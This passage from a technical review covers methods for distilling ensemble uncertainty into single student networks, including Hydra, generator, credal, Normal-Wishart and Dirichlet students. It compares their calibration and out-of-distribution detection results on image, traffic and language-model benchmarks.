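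The heads can also be large. Penso and colleagues built a Hydra student with 120 heads for CIFAR-10 that took up 3.95 gigabytes, compared with 5.12 for the whole ensemble and 0.044 for one network. Each head was about three quarters the size of a full network. Smaller heads take up less space but have less capacity to imitate their ensemble members. *Simple Regularisation for Uncertainty-Aware Knowledge Distillation* (2022) also criticises the multi-step training and the limited choice of student architecture. It proposes Hydra+, which adds a term to the loss that rewards diversity and is intended to train in one step.

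### Transfer inputs that expose disagreement

Separate heads do not help if the members agree on every input in the transfer set. In Penso and colleagues' ensemble, agreement on CIFAR-100 was 97.5% for training images and 72.0% for test images.

In 2021, Nam and colleagues addressed this by perturbing the training images. Their student was a BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights. As Penso and colleagues describe it, the method either adds Gaussian noise or uses output diversified sampling, which picks a random direction in output space and changes the pixels to move the outputs in that direction. The second option resembles an adversarial attack and requires extra gradient computations at every training step.

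Penso and colleagues use mixup, which blends two training images x_i and x_j:

x = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j

Mixup blends two images using a weight λ, drawn from a Beta distribution that favours values near 0 and 1, so most blends look mainly like one of the two. The ensemble members predict on the blends, and the student learns from those predictions. Agreement on the blended CIFAR-100 images was 88.6%, which closes about a third of the gap in agreement between training and test images. Mixup needs no new images, which matters in fields such as medical imaging, where even unlabelled data are scarce.

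### Generating predictions from noise

Penso and colleagues use a generator as the student, a network that takes random noise ε along with the image. The input has three noise channels and three colour channels, and the network adds more noise at five later points. Each noise sample stands in for one ensemble member, so running the network with 120 samples gives 120 predictions.

The loss compares the generated predictions with the ensemble's as two groups. Let p_i be the predictions of member i for a whole batch of images, joined into one long vector, and let q_j be the same for noise sample j. With a kernel k, which measures how similar two vectors are, the loss is

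L = (1/M²) Σ_i,j [k(p_i, p_j) + k(q_i, q_j) − 2k(p_i, q_j)]

No noise sample has to match a particular member. Because each vector covers the whole batch, the loss also depends on which predictions occur together. Penso and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that detects two nearby objects. If each detection has a 50% chance of being real, the chance that at least one is real is 75% if they are independent, but 50% if either both are real or neither is. Separate Dirichlets for the two detections cannot represent this difference.

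The results below are in per cent. A good student's agreement should be close to the ensemble's.

| Model | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 agreement | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 agreement | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 120 | 94.4 | 86.1 | 5.6 | 77.8 | 72.0 | 3.1 |
| Dirichlet student | 91.0 | 100.0 | 6.4 | 71.2 | 100.0 | 14.5 |
| Hydra | 91.1 | 94.6 | 5.4 | 69.6 | 93.8 | 29.8 |
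| Nam and colleagues, Gaussian noise | 90.3 | 95.9 | 2.5 | 72.4 | 86.0 | 4.6 |
| Nam and colleagues, output diversified sampling | 89.4 | 95.5 | 2.7 | 71.9 | 87.9 | 4.5 |
| Generator with mixup | 93.6 | 93.3 | 0.7 | 74.5 | 87.8 | 1.6 |

The generator has the best accuracy and calibration of the students, but on CIFAR-100 it loses more than half of the ensemble's disagreement. Much of its advantage comes from mixup. Without mixup, its CIFAR-100 accuracy was 68.3% and its ECE was 9.6%. Mixup did not help the Dirichlet student on CIFAR-100. Nam and colleagues' more elaborate perturbations did no better than Gaussian noise, but memory limits restricted their student to eight members, so this was not a full test of the method.

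The choice of teacher also mattered. When Penso and colleagues trained the ensemble on ten resampled versions of CIFAR-100, the generator had an agreement of 69.0%, compared with 65.5% for the teacher, and was only one percentage point less accurate. On STL-10, which has only 500 labelled images per class, the same procedure gave an agreement of 95.5% for the generator and 74.0% for the teacher.

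The generator is about the size of one ensemble member, so it needs only a small fraction of the ensemble's parameters. It produced 120 predictions in 0.020 seconds, while the ensemble took 4.075 seconds. But it still makes 120 forward passes, which the graphics processor runs in parallel. Most of the speed advantage would disappear on a device without the spare capacity to do this.

Park and colleagues avoid the repeated passes with a method they call Gaussian distillation. Their student computes an average logit vector μ(x) and a set of q features Φ(x), and a random matrix Z turns these into the logits of one member:

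f(x) = μ(x) + L Z Φ(x)

L is a learned matrix, and Z has independent standard Gaussian entries. Each member uses the same Z for every input, so this student also captures how predictions for different inputs vary together. Generating another member takes only a new Z and a matrix multiplication. In effect, the members are Hydra heads with random weights. Park and colleagues report that this student gives better uncertainty estimates than Hydra or Dirichlet distillation.

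For any single input, however, the logits follow one Gaussian, which also cannot represent an ensemble whose members split into separate groups. If the Gaussian's mean and variance match those of the logits from the ensemble split between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), it puts about 47% of its probability on predictions that give the first class between 0.2 and 0.8, almost as much as the Dirichlet does.

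### Probability intervals

Credal ensemble distillation (Wang et al., AAAI 2026) keeps only the lowest and highest probability that any ensemble member gives each class. All the probability vectors within these limits form a credal set. For the two camps, both classes get the interval from 0.1 to 0.9.

The student still has to predict a class, so the method also derives a single probability vector from the intervals. With l_c for the lower limit of class c and Δ_c for the width of its interval, this vector is

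p_c = l_c + βΔ_c, where β = (1 − Σ l_c) / Σ Δ_c

Each probability p_c is the lower limit of its interval plus a fraction β of the interval's width. β is the same for every class and is chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. The student has 2K + 1 outputs: K for the probabilities, K for the widths and one for β. Its loss is the cross-entropy on p_c plus the squared errors of the widths and of β. Training needs no annealing, and a constant temperature of 2.5 worked best.

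Total uncertainty is the highest entropy of any vector in the credal set, data uncertainty is the lowest, and knowledge uncertainty is the difference. For the two camps, these are 0.69, 0.33 and 0.37, the same as the ensemble's values. But an ensemble with members spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9 would have the same intervals, so the student's output cannot distinguish two camps from an even spread.

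The intervals are also very sensitive to outliers. In the earlier example, with four members at (0.5, 0.5) and an outlier at (0.999, 0.001), they give a knowledge uncertainty of 0.69, compared with 0.12 under the ensemble formula. The prediction becomes (0.75, 0.25), which is further from the members' average than the fitted Dirichlet's mean was.

Wang and colleagues distilled ensembles of five networks trained on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over 15 students of each kind. The ResNet-50 networks started from pretrained weights. The last four columns give the AUROC for detecting images of house numbers and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. All values are percentages.

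| Model | Accuracy | ECE | House numbers, knowledge | House numbers, total | Corrupted, knowledge | Corrupted, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ensemble | 93.5 | 1.5 | 90.0 | 91.5 | 93.2 | 96.5 |
| VGG-16, mean student | 92.2 | 6.9 | none | 91.1 | none | 94.7 |
| VGG-16, Dirichlet student | 91.1 | 3.8 | 90.9 | 91.0 | 93.8 | 95.5 |
| VGG-16, credal student | 92.2 | 6.7 | 93.6 | 92.5 | 96.5 | 95.6 |
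| ResNet-50, ensemble | 93.4 | 1.3 | 89.5 | 94.9 | 87.8 | 94.1 |
| ResNet-50, mean student | 92.0 | 6.6 | none | 94.0 | none | 94.1 |
| ResNet-50, Dirichlet student | 80.4 | 10.8 | 86.8 | 88.8 | 89.5 | 91.0 |
| ResNet-50, credal student | 91.8 | 6.3 | 96.7 | 94.8 | 96.8 | 95.2 |

Using knowledge uncertainty, the credal student detects unfamiliar images better than both the Dirichlet student and the ensemble. Its large lead over the Dirichlet student on ResNet-50 is weak evidence about the two kinds of output, because that Dirichlet student had not learned to classify properly. VGG-16 gives a fairer comparison, and there the lead is just under three points on both sets. On ResNet-18, the credal student reached 88.7% on house numbers, the Dirichlet student 87.8%, and the mean student, using total uncertainty, 89.2%.

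The student beats its own teacher by an oddly large margin, possibly because Wang and colleagues scored the ensemble with mutual information and the student with the entropy range of its credal set. They did not score the ensemble with its own intervals, so their comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from the measure and how much from distillation.

The Dirichlet student was better calibrated than the credal student on both VGG-16 and ResNet-18, with an ECE of 2.8% against 4.8% on ResNet-18. However, ECE evaluates only the single prediction, not the intervals.

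The credal student took 2.26 seconds to run on the CIFAR-10 test set. One ordinary network took 2.22 seconds, and the five-member ensemble took five times as long as that network. Training the student took about as long per epoch as training all five members. Larger teachers, with up to 30 members, brought no clear improvement. Wang and colleagues have not yet extended the method to 100 or 1,000 classes, where most of the teacher's probabilities are close to zero and could make the squared-error terms unstable.

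### Students that predict a number

The Dirichlet applies only to classification. A regression network predicts a quantity, such as the distance to an object, and usually outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian. *Regression Prior Networks* (Malinin, Chervontsev and colleagues, 2020) distills an ensemble of such networks into a student that outputs a Normal-Wishart distribution, a distribution over Gaussians.

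For a single predicted quantity, it has four parameters: m, the average of the means; a scale s; and κ and ν, which play the role of the Dirichlet's precision. The variance of the prediction splits into two parts:

data uncertainty = s / (ν − 2)

knowledge uncertainty = s / (κ(ν − 2))

With s = 8, ν = 10 and κ = 4, the data uncertainty is 1 and the knowledge uncertainty is 0.25. The student learns by maximising the likelihood of the ensemble members' means and variances. As with the Dirichlet, training starts with the members' predictions pulled towards their average and gradually restores their spread.

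Malinin and colleagues tested this on estimating the depth of every pixel in a photograph, using indoor scenes from NYU Depth and road scenes from KITTI. The teacher was an ensemble of five networks. On KITTI, the root-mean-square error was 3.55 metres for a single network, 3.36 for the ensemble and 3.37 for the student. On NYU Depth, the student kept less of the ensemble's improvement. The errors were 0.456 metres for a single network, 0.438 for the ensemble and 0.451 for the student. The student's NLL was better than the ensemble's on both datasets, perhaps because its predictions had heavier tails and were less overconfident.

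For OOD detection, the score was the average KL divergence between pairs of Gaussians, either from the ensemble's members or drawn from the student's distribution. The OOD images were of bedrooms and churches. The table also includes a student that outputs one Gaussian per member, the regression counterpart of Hydra. AUROC values are percentages.

| Model | NYU, bedrooms | NYU, churches | KITTI, bedrooms | KITTI, churches |
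|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 67.2 | 69.6 | 82.2 | 77.9 |
| One Gaussian per member | 48.8 | 11.9 | 44.8 | 50.6 |
| Normal-Wishart student | 80.6 | 95.2 | 86.8 | 80.6 |

The more flexible student did far worse here. Malinin and colleagues suggest that its output heads lacked the capacity to imitate each ensemble member, while the Normal-Wishart student only had to learn the overall spread. The Normal-Wishart student also exaggerates the spread on unfamiliar inputs, as Dirichlet students do, and this may be why it beat its teacher.

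The choice of uncertainty measure mattered even more. With total variance as the score, the KITTI student's AUROC was about 2% on both OOD sets, because it almost always assigned lower variance to images of bedrooms and churches than to images of roads. It predicted short distances for the bedrooms and churches, and the variance shrinks with the distance. The KL divergence avoids this problem because it does not depend on scale.

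### Two alternatives to training a student

Anyone who can run the whole ensemble does not need a student to get a Dirichlet. *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, from April 2026, calculates one for each input from the members' average probability μ_c and variance σ_c² for each class:

α₀ = average over classes of [μ_c(1 − μ_c)/σ_c² − 1], and α_c = α₀μ_c

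In a test on photographs of skin conditions, the model could decline to answer, with a threshold meant to keep errors at 10%. With 50 networks, the method answered 70% of the cases and got 89.9% of those right. Two evidential networks answered 56% and 63% of the cases, with about 91% right. Each evidential result came from a single network, and the experiment did not include a distilled student. The Dirichlet may also have contributed little. The method uses the Dirichlet's variance to decide when to decline, and this is close to the variance of the 50 networks' predictions, which can be calculated without a Dirichlet.

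The study also refined each Dirichlet by maximum likelihood, the criterion that the original distillation loss uses. On CIFAR-100, this made the predictions underconfident, and the NLL was consistently higher than with the simple formula. Some of the Dirichlet student's calibration problems may therefore come from its loss, and a student trained to match means and variances might avoid them.

*Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, March 2026) builds a credal set from one trained classifier, without an ensemble or a student. The method adds a constant t to the logit of one class for every training example, which makes the training labels less likely under the model. It finds the lowest and highest t that keep the likelihood above a chosen fraction of its original value, then applies both to a new input to get an interval for that class's probability.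 Repeating this for each class gives the credal set.

The method takes almost no computation and works with large pretrained models that few people could retrain, such as the image–text model CLIP. On CIFAR-10, it compared well with several ensemble methods at producing intervals that contain the distribution of human annotators' labels without being too wide. The ensemble methods were slightly better at OOD detection.

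But the intervals contain no information about the input beyond the softmax output. Adding t to a class's logit multiplies the odds of that class by e^t, and the limits on t are the same for every input. If t can range from −0.5 to 0.5, every input that gives the class a probability of 0.5 gets the interval from 0.38 to 0.62. An ambiguous digit and an unfamiliar letter with the same softmax output therefore get the same intervals, so decalibration cannot replace the disagreement between separately trained networks.

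### When a richer output is worth its cost

The classification students differ in what they store, what they compute and what they can represent. S is the number of noise samples.

| Student | Parameters | Forward passes | Separate camps | Links between inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet | 1× | 1 | no | no |
| Hydra | one body and M heads | one body and M heads | yes | yes |
| Generator | about 1× | S | yes | yes |
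| Gaussian distillation | about 1× | 1 | no | yes |
| Credal | about 1× | 1 | no | no |

A student gains little from an output richer than a single Dirichlet if a Dirichlet fitted directly to the ensemble's predictions ranks held-out and unfamiliar inputs by uncertainty about as well as the ensemble does. In that case, it is more useful to improve the transfer set or the teacher.

If the application only needs to rank inputs by uncertainty, for example to send doubtful cases to a person, a student that runs once per input is the sensible starting point. The credal student is a reasonable candidate with ten classes or fewer, but it should first outperform a mean student scored by total uncertainty.

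Separate predictions are worth the extra memory or computation when the next step depends on what the alternatives are. For instance, a planner may need to know that an object is either a cyclist or a parked motorcycle, and an average of the two would be misleading. Hydra's heads may be practical for an ensemble of about five members. For a hundred members, a generator needs far less memory, but the hardware must be able to run many passes at once. When a decision combines predictions for several inputs, Gaussian distillation can represent how they vary together in a single pass. It is less suitable when the main concern is whether the ensemble members split into groups that disagree.

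## Students with fewer parameters than the teacher

Most of the students described so far are about the size of one ensemble member. Distilling ten networks with 25 million parameters each into a student of that size reduces the forward passes from ten to one and the stored parameters from 250 million to 25 million. A student with 2.5 million parameters reduces storage by another factor of ten, and its single forward pass takes less computation.

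The ImageNet students in *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* had the same architecture as one member of the teacher ensemble, and so did the Dirichlet students distilled from the language model Mistral, so these experiments test only the first saving. Studies of smaller students mostly report accuracy and sometimes calibration, but very few measure knowledge uncertainty. The teacher in these studies is usually a single network, so the student has no disagreement between members to learn from.

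### The two savings on a laptop

In *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, Abbasi (2026) timed both steps on a laptop processor. The networks had to identify which of 102 web services had produced a stretch of encrypted traffic.

| Model | Parameters | Milliseconds per input |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 11.3 million | 19.1 |
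| One member | 2.3 million | 3.6 |
| Single wide network | 10.3 million | 12.3 |
| Student | 0.1 million | 0.5 |

Going from five passes to one made prediction 5.4 times faster. The student has 22 times fewer parameters than one ensemble member, but shrinking the network made prediction only another 7.1 times faster. The wide network also needs only one pass, but that pass takes more than three times as long as an ensemble member's.

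A single speed-up figure combines these effects. In *DUDES* (2023), where the networks label every pixel of a street scene, the student took 18.5 milliseconds per image and its teacher, an ensemble, took 217.1. The student was also more accurate, but it started from weights pretrained on ImageNet and the ensemble did not, so the accuracy gain is not evidence that distillation improves accuracy.

### How a teacher passes on overconfidence

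A student trained only on the teacher's average prediction reaches its lowest loss by copying it, including any excess confidence. Adding the labels to the loss does not correct this. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, write an overconfident teacher's output as a mixture, (1 − k)p + ky, where p is a calibrated prediction, y puts all the probability on the labelled class, and k measures the overconfidence. If distillation has weight w and the label has weight 1 − w, the loss for a student output q becomes

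L = −(1 − w + wk) Σ y_c log q_c − w(1 − k) Σ p_c log q_c

With w = 0.9 and a calibrated teacher, the hard label has a weight of 0.1. With k = 0.5, that weight rises to 0.55, so the student learns mostly from hard labels, as an ordinary overconfident network does.

Kim, Park and colleagues then softened two teachers by dividing their logits by 1.5 before distillation. This is temperature scaling, which leaves the predicted class unchanged. The CIFAR-100 results, in per cent, were:

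| Teacher and student | Teacher accuracy | Teacher ECE | Student accuracy | Student ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32×4 to ShuffleNetV1 | 79.4 | 9.3 | 72.7 | 16.9 |
| The same, teacher softened | 79.4 | 2.9 | 73.7 | 8.7 |
| 40-layer to 16-layer Wide ResNet | 75.6 | 11.2 | 75.3 | 11.1 |
| The same, teacher softened | 75.6 | 3.0 | 75.9 | 3.6 |

In the first row, the average confidence inferred from the published values is about 89% for the teacher and 90% for the student, although the student's accuracy was almost seven percentage points lower. The two Wide ResNets had about the same accuracy and almost the same ECE.

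Across 17 teachers, the teacher's calibration error explained at least 90% of the variance in student accuracy, while its accuracy explained 56% to 68%. Yang and Song (2021), in *Rethinking the Knowledge Distillation From the Perspective of Model Calibration*, had already suggested that large teachers can be too overconfident for students to imitate. After they calibrated the teachers, larger teachers produced better students.

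These are correlations, but Abbasi tested the transfer experimentally. He added a feature to the teacher's training data that usually or always revealed the label. The student never saw this feature, yet its ECE was 0.9 points higher than that of a student whose teacher had trained without it. The overconfidence could only have come from the teacher's probabilities. The same student was slightly better at detecting unknown services, with an AUROC 2.0 points higher.

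A less accurate student does not have to be badly calibrated. In *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026) distilled four teachers into a MobileNet with 2.6 million parameters. The largest teacher, ConvNeXt-Large, has roughly 200 million. The student learned without labels, from the teacher's predictions on mixup blends of CIFAR-100 images. All values are percentages.

| Teacher | Teacher accuracy | Teacher confidence | Student accuracy | Student confidence | Student ECE |
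|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Large | 92.2 | 91.9 | 86.3 | 87.5 | 2.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.5 | 92.7 | 85.8 | 88.8 | 3.2 |
| ResNet152V2 | 82.6 | 88.7 | 84.1 | 88.9 | 5.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 82.0 | 79.1 | 81.1 | 77.5 | 3.6 |

With the two strongest teachers, the student's confidence fell along with its accuracy. With the other two, the student had the same bias as its teacher, overconfident in one case and underconfident in the other. The blends probably helped, since distillation without them gave the ConvNeXt-Large student an ECE of 4.0%. *Distilling Calibrated Student from an Uncalibrated Teacher* (Mishra, 2023) had earlier combined distillation with mixup and similar methods to calibrate the student.

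Medina and colleagues also report that distillation cut ECE about tenfold compared with an undistilled MobileNet, but some of their baseline values cannot be right. On ImageNet, the undistilled network has an average confidence of 86.0% and an accuracy of 70.1%. ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between them, 15.9 points, yet the published value is 12.7%.

### Making the teacher less certain where it is wrong

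Temperature scaling softens every prediction by the same rule. Calibrated uncertainty distillation, which Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose in *Trust the uncertain teacher*, concentrates on difficult examples. The teacher's training loss rewards high entropy on examples that it gets wrong or is unsure about. If its top class is still wrong, the method moves some of that class's probability to the labelled class before the student sees it:

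amount moved = min(0.5 p_wrong, 0.7 (p_wrong − p_right))

If the teacher gives a probability of 0.8 to the wrong class and 0.15 to the right one, the method moves 0.4 from the first to the second, which leaves 0.4 and 0.55. The other classes keep their probabilities.

The teacher was BERT-base, a language model with 12 layers of width 768, fine-tuned to classify short texts. A student with 4 layers of width 256 reached an average accuracy of 92.5% on five datasets, compared with 88.2% for ordinary distillation and 94.3% for the teacher. OOD detection improved less. With bank customers' questions as the in-distribution data, the student's AUROC was 94.5% and 96.8% on two sets of other requests, compared with 93.9% and 95.8% for the next-best distillation method.

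Kim, Kim and colleagues describe these students as better calibrated, but this is true only for wrong predictions. ECE on wrong predictions equals the average confidence, because their accuracy is zero. On the banking questions it fell to 27.7%, compared with at least 74.7% for the other methods. Over all predictions, the new method had the highest ECE of the four on every dataset. On the banking questions its ECE was 35.9%, compared with 3.9% for the next-best method for OOD detection. The student was right more than nine times out of ten, but its average confidence was below 60%. Its confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones better than that of a student trained by ordinary distillation, with an AUROC of 0.92 against 0.83. Underconfidence may be safer than overconfidence, as Kim, Kim and colleagues argue, but a system that refers every prediction with confidence below 80%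 to a person would refer far too many.

Averaging a teacher's predictions over several plausible sets of weights also softens them. In *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026), a Bayesian teacher that was only 0.26 points more accurate than an ordinary one raised a student's accuracy by 3.18 points. That comparison doesn't cover the student's uncertainty.

### When the student is too small for the average

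The average of many networks can be a more complicated function than any one of them, so even a student the same size as one of those networks may be unable to represent it. Vadera and Marlin (2019), in *Assessing the Robustness of Bayesian Dark Knowledge to Posterior Uncertainty*, tested this on images of handwritten digits with a square patch hidden in each. The teacher was a large collection of sampled networks, each with two hidden layers of 400 units, and the student had the same architecture plus dropout.

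On complete images, the student's NLL was close to the teacher's, but a large gap opened when a quarter of each image was hidden. Making the student's hidden layers five times as wide closed about 60% of that gap but required nearly 12 times as many parameters. The gap shrank again when almost the whole image was hidden, because giving every digit the same probability is easy to learn. Cases in between were harder because the right degree of uncertainty varies from image to image.

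*Efficient Evaluation-Time Uncertainty Estimation by Improved Distillation* (2019) makes the same diagnosis and suggests either a larger student or sharper targets. Sharper targets are easier to fit, but they discard some of the uncertainty that distillation was supposed to preserve. However, in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), the student had the most trouble reproducing the teacher's probabilities where the teacher was most confident.

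### Copying a Dirichlet into a smaller network

The studies above concern the mean. Xiang, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, also transfer a spread, by distilling one evidential network into a smaller one. Both networks learn from labels with the expected cross-entropy, and the student has an additional loss:

L = KL(m_T ‖ m_S) + γ KL(Dir(α_T) ‖ Dir(α_S))

T and S stand for teacher and student, m is the Dirichlet mean, and γ is 1 in the experiments. The first term matches the proportions of the parameters, and the second also matches their size, which determines the precision.

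On CIFAR-100, a 32-layer ResNet teacher reached 79.5% accuracy, and an 8-layer student trained alone reached 72.8%. Distillation raised the student's accuracy to 74.5% with the first term, 76.4% with the second and 77.2% with both. Replacing the second term with a plain squared difference between the two networks' outputs still gave 76.8%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from matching the size of the outputs, whether or not the loss treats them as a Dirichlet.

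The experiments compare accuracy, so they do not show whether the student's precision is useful for calibration or OOD detection. The teacher learned from labels with no penalty on its evidence, so its precision does not measure knowledge uncertainty, and a student that copied it perfectly would have the same fault.

### A small Dirichlet student of an ensemble

Abbasi's experiment comes closest to the missing test, because its teacher was an ensemble and one of its 101,000-parameter students learned a Dirichlet with the proxy loss. The test data included services that none of the networks had trained on. Macro-F1 measures classification quality and gives every service equal weight. The last column shows the change in AUROC compared with a small network trained on labels. The score used for this AUROC is an input's distance from the nearest class in the network's internal features. All values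 are in per cent or percentage points.

| Model | Macro-F1 | AUROC, energy | AUROC, highest probability | Change in AUROC, feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 86.0 | 83.6 | 86.8 | +7.3 |
| Small network, labels only | 80.6 | 83.5 | 84.4 | 0 |
| Small network, label smoothing | 79.7 | 81.4 | 83.6 | +8.7 |
| Mean student, temperature 1 | 80.6 | 83.4 | 84.3 | −0.3 |
| Mean student, temperature 4 | 79.0 | 80.9 | 82.4 | +7.6 |
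| Dirichlet student | 80.1 | 74.2 | 83.5 | +7.4 |

With the exponential output that the proxy loss normally uses, energy ranks inputs exactly as the precision does. The energy column therefore tests the Dirichlet student's precision, and its 74.2% is the worst result in the table. The highest probability, which comes from the mean, worked nearly as well as it did for the other small networks. So the student learned the mean reasonably well but the precision poorly.

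Abbasi suggests two causes. He had capped the target precision at 10,000, which may have led the student to match the overall scale of the outputs instead of the members' disagreement. The members also disagreed little. He did not train a Dirichlet student the size of one member, so the result does not show how much of the damage came from the student's smaller size.

The last column is more favourable to the Dirichlet student, whose features separated unknown services about as well as the ensemble's did, though the comparison is rough because the features differ in size. But label smoothing, which needs no teacher, did slightly better. Abbasi added this analysis after seeing the main results, so it needs repeating on other data.

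At temperature 1, the ensemble's predictions were almost as sharp as labels, and the mean student was practically the same as a network trained without a teacher. At temperature 4, the student learned the teacher's pattern of scores but was worse at detecting unknown services by energy than a directly trained network of the same size. The gap was 1.7 points for the widest student, 2.6 for the standard one and 3.0 for the narrowest.

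A small network can reproduce an uncertainty score when it is trained to predict that score directly. In *Knowledge Distillation of a Normalising Flow for Real-Time Anomaly Detection* (2026), the teacher scores how unusual a particle collision is, and a student with 325 times fewer parameters learns to predict the score. The student's scores closely matched the teacher's, even on kinds of collision that were absent from training. This result may not carry over to uncertainty measured by disagreement between classifiers, because the teacher's score comes from a density model. Still, a small student that predicts knowledge uncertainty directly seems worth trying. Vadera and colleagues trained students to predict it directly, and also found that distillation can be very sensitive to the student's capacity.

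### What temperature scaling can repair

Softening the teacher removed only about half of ShuffleNet's calibration error, because the student added overconfidence. Correcting the rest requires fitting a temperature to the student after distillation, using held-out labelled data. This corrects confidence that is too high or too low overall, but it cannot restore information about which inputs are doubtful. In Abbasi's test, temperature scaling of the directly trained small network left its energy AUROC at 83.5% and raised the AUROC of the highest probability from 84.4% to 84.5%.

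Raising the temperature during distillation is a less reliable way to improve calibration. When Medina and colleagues raised it from 2 to 10, the ECE of the ResNet152V2 student fell from 5.0% to 3.7%, but the ECE of the ConvNeXt-Tiny student, which was already underconfident, rose from 3.6% to 6.7%. Both students became less accurate.

For a Dirichlet student, one temperature changes the mean and the precision together. Logits of (4, 2, 0) give the first class a mean probability of 0.87 and a precision of 63. Dividing them by 2 reduces these to 0.67 and 11. A temperature that calibrates the mean can therefore spoil the spread. Adding a second constant separates the two:

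α_c = exp(z_c/T + b)

One can fit T to held-out labels and then choose b so that the average spread matches the teacher's on held-out inputs. Changing b does not affect the mean or the order of the precisions, so it could not have improved the Dirichlet student's 74.2%.

A weak student's uncertainty estimates may be of little use even after a successful correction. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) considers methods that return a set of possible classes with a guaranteed chance of including the right one. The guarantee still holds when these methods are applied to a weak student, but the sets are uninformative.

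## Distilling the uncertainty of language models

Few people can afford to train several copies of a language model with billions of parameters to measure how often they disagree. Most methods instead get several predictions from one trained model by changing the prompt, a small set of added weights, or the random choices made while generating an answer. The spread in predictions measures something different in each case and takes a different amount of computation to produce, which affects both what a student model can learn and how much computation it saves.

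### Prompts, adapters and repeated answers

A prompt ensemble gives the model the same task in several wordings and averages the predictions. Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, use a version called Bayesian Prompt Ensembles (BayesPE), which weights the prompts using a small labelled dataset. The weights w_i maximise

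Σ_j [Σ_i w_i ln p(y_j | prompt i, x_j) − Σ_i w_i ln w_i]

Each prompt's weight is proportional to the exponential of its average log-probability for the right label. A prompt with an NLL of 0.20 gets only 1.1 times the weight of one with an NLL of 0.30. The model is the same for every prompt, so disagreement between the predictions shows how much they depend on the wording. A model that makes the same mistake under every wording has no knowledge uncertainty by this measure.

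Another approach varies a small part of the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each large weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices, called an adapter. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, estimate a posterior over the adapters only. Their Laplace approximation centres a Gaussian on the trained adapter weights θ̂ and makes it narrow in directions where small changes would fit the data much worse. They then approximate the model's logits by a straight line around θ̂:

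f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ̂) + J(x)(θ − θ̂)

J(x) contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the adapter weights. If the weights have covariance Σ, the logits follow a Gaussian with covariance JΣJᵀ. Drawing 10,000 samples therefore requires 10,000 small random vectors rather than 10,000 passes through the model.

In 2023, Yang and colleagues fitted a posterior over the adapter weights after fine-tuning. This reduced the ECE of Llama 2 7B on a small commonsense dataset from 31.2% to 2.1%, with accuracy almost unchanged at 67%. An ensemble of three separately trained adapters had an ECE of 24.7%. Fitting the posterior added 1–5% to the memory used in fine-tuning and 2–14% to the time. Temperature scaling, a simpler method for which they set aside labelled data, was competitive and did better on one of the six datasets. *BLoB* (2024) learns a distribution over the adapter weights during fine-tuning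 instead of fitting one afterwards.

The model can also answer the same question repeatedly, choosing each token at random according to the probabilities it predicts. The answers may differ because the model lacks the relevant knowledge or because the question has several good answers, so their spread mixes knowledge and data uncertainty.

| Source of spread | Computation per input | What disagreement reflects |
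|---|---|---|
| Prompt ensemble | One pass per prompt, usually 10–20 | Sensitivity to wording |
| Laplace adapter, linearised | One forward pass, about one backward pass per class, then cheap samples | Uncertainty about the fine-tuning |
| Sampled adapter weights | One pass per sample | Uncertainty about the fine-tuning |
| Repeated answers | One complete answer per sample | Ambiguity and lack of knowledge together |

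### Mistral 7B as teacher and student

Nemani and colleagues distilled a BayesPE teacher and a Laplace teacher into students that need only one forward pass per text. Teachers and students all used Mistral 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, so distillation reduced the number of forward passes but not the number of parameters. The tasks were to classify Amazon product reviews and sentences from film reviews (SST2) as positive or negative, to detect spam in YouTube comments, and to sort questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics. Each training set had 10,000 texts, except for YouTube, which had 1,100.

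Each student was a LoRA adapter with a new output layer. One kind of student had a softmax output and was trained to match the teacher's average prediction. The other had a Dirichlet output with parameters 1 + softplus(z_c) and was trained on the teacher's separate predictions with the Dirichlet likelihood loss.

The Dirichlet student ran 11 times faster than the BayesPE teacher on YouTube, 14 times on SST2, 17 times on Amazon and 36 times on Yahoo, where the time for 5,000 texts fell from 9,852 seconds to 268. The factor of 36 exceeds the number of prompts, so running fewer passes probably does not explain the whole speedup. Nemani and colleagues expect a larger speedup over the Laplace teacher, from which they drew 10,000 samples, but they give no times. If those samples come from linearised logits, most of them take almost no computation, and the speedup could be much smaller.

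The table shows accuracy and ECE in per cent.

| Teacher and data | Accuracy, teacher | Accuracy, Dirichlet | Accuracy, softmax | ECE, teacher | ECE, Dirichlet | ECE, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BayesPE, Amazon | 95.9 | 95.8 | 95.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| BayesPE, SST2 | 95.5 | 95.4 | 95.2 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| BayesPE, YouTube | 87.5 | 90.0 | 89.2 | 3.1 | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| BayesPE, Yahoo | 59.3 | 61.0 | 60.9 | 19.4 | 4.2 | 12.3 |
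| Laplace, Amazon | 97.3 | 96.6 | 96.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Laplace, SST2 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
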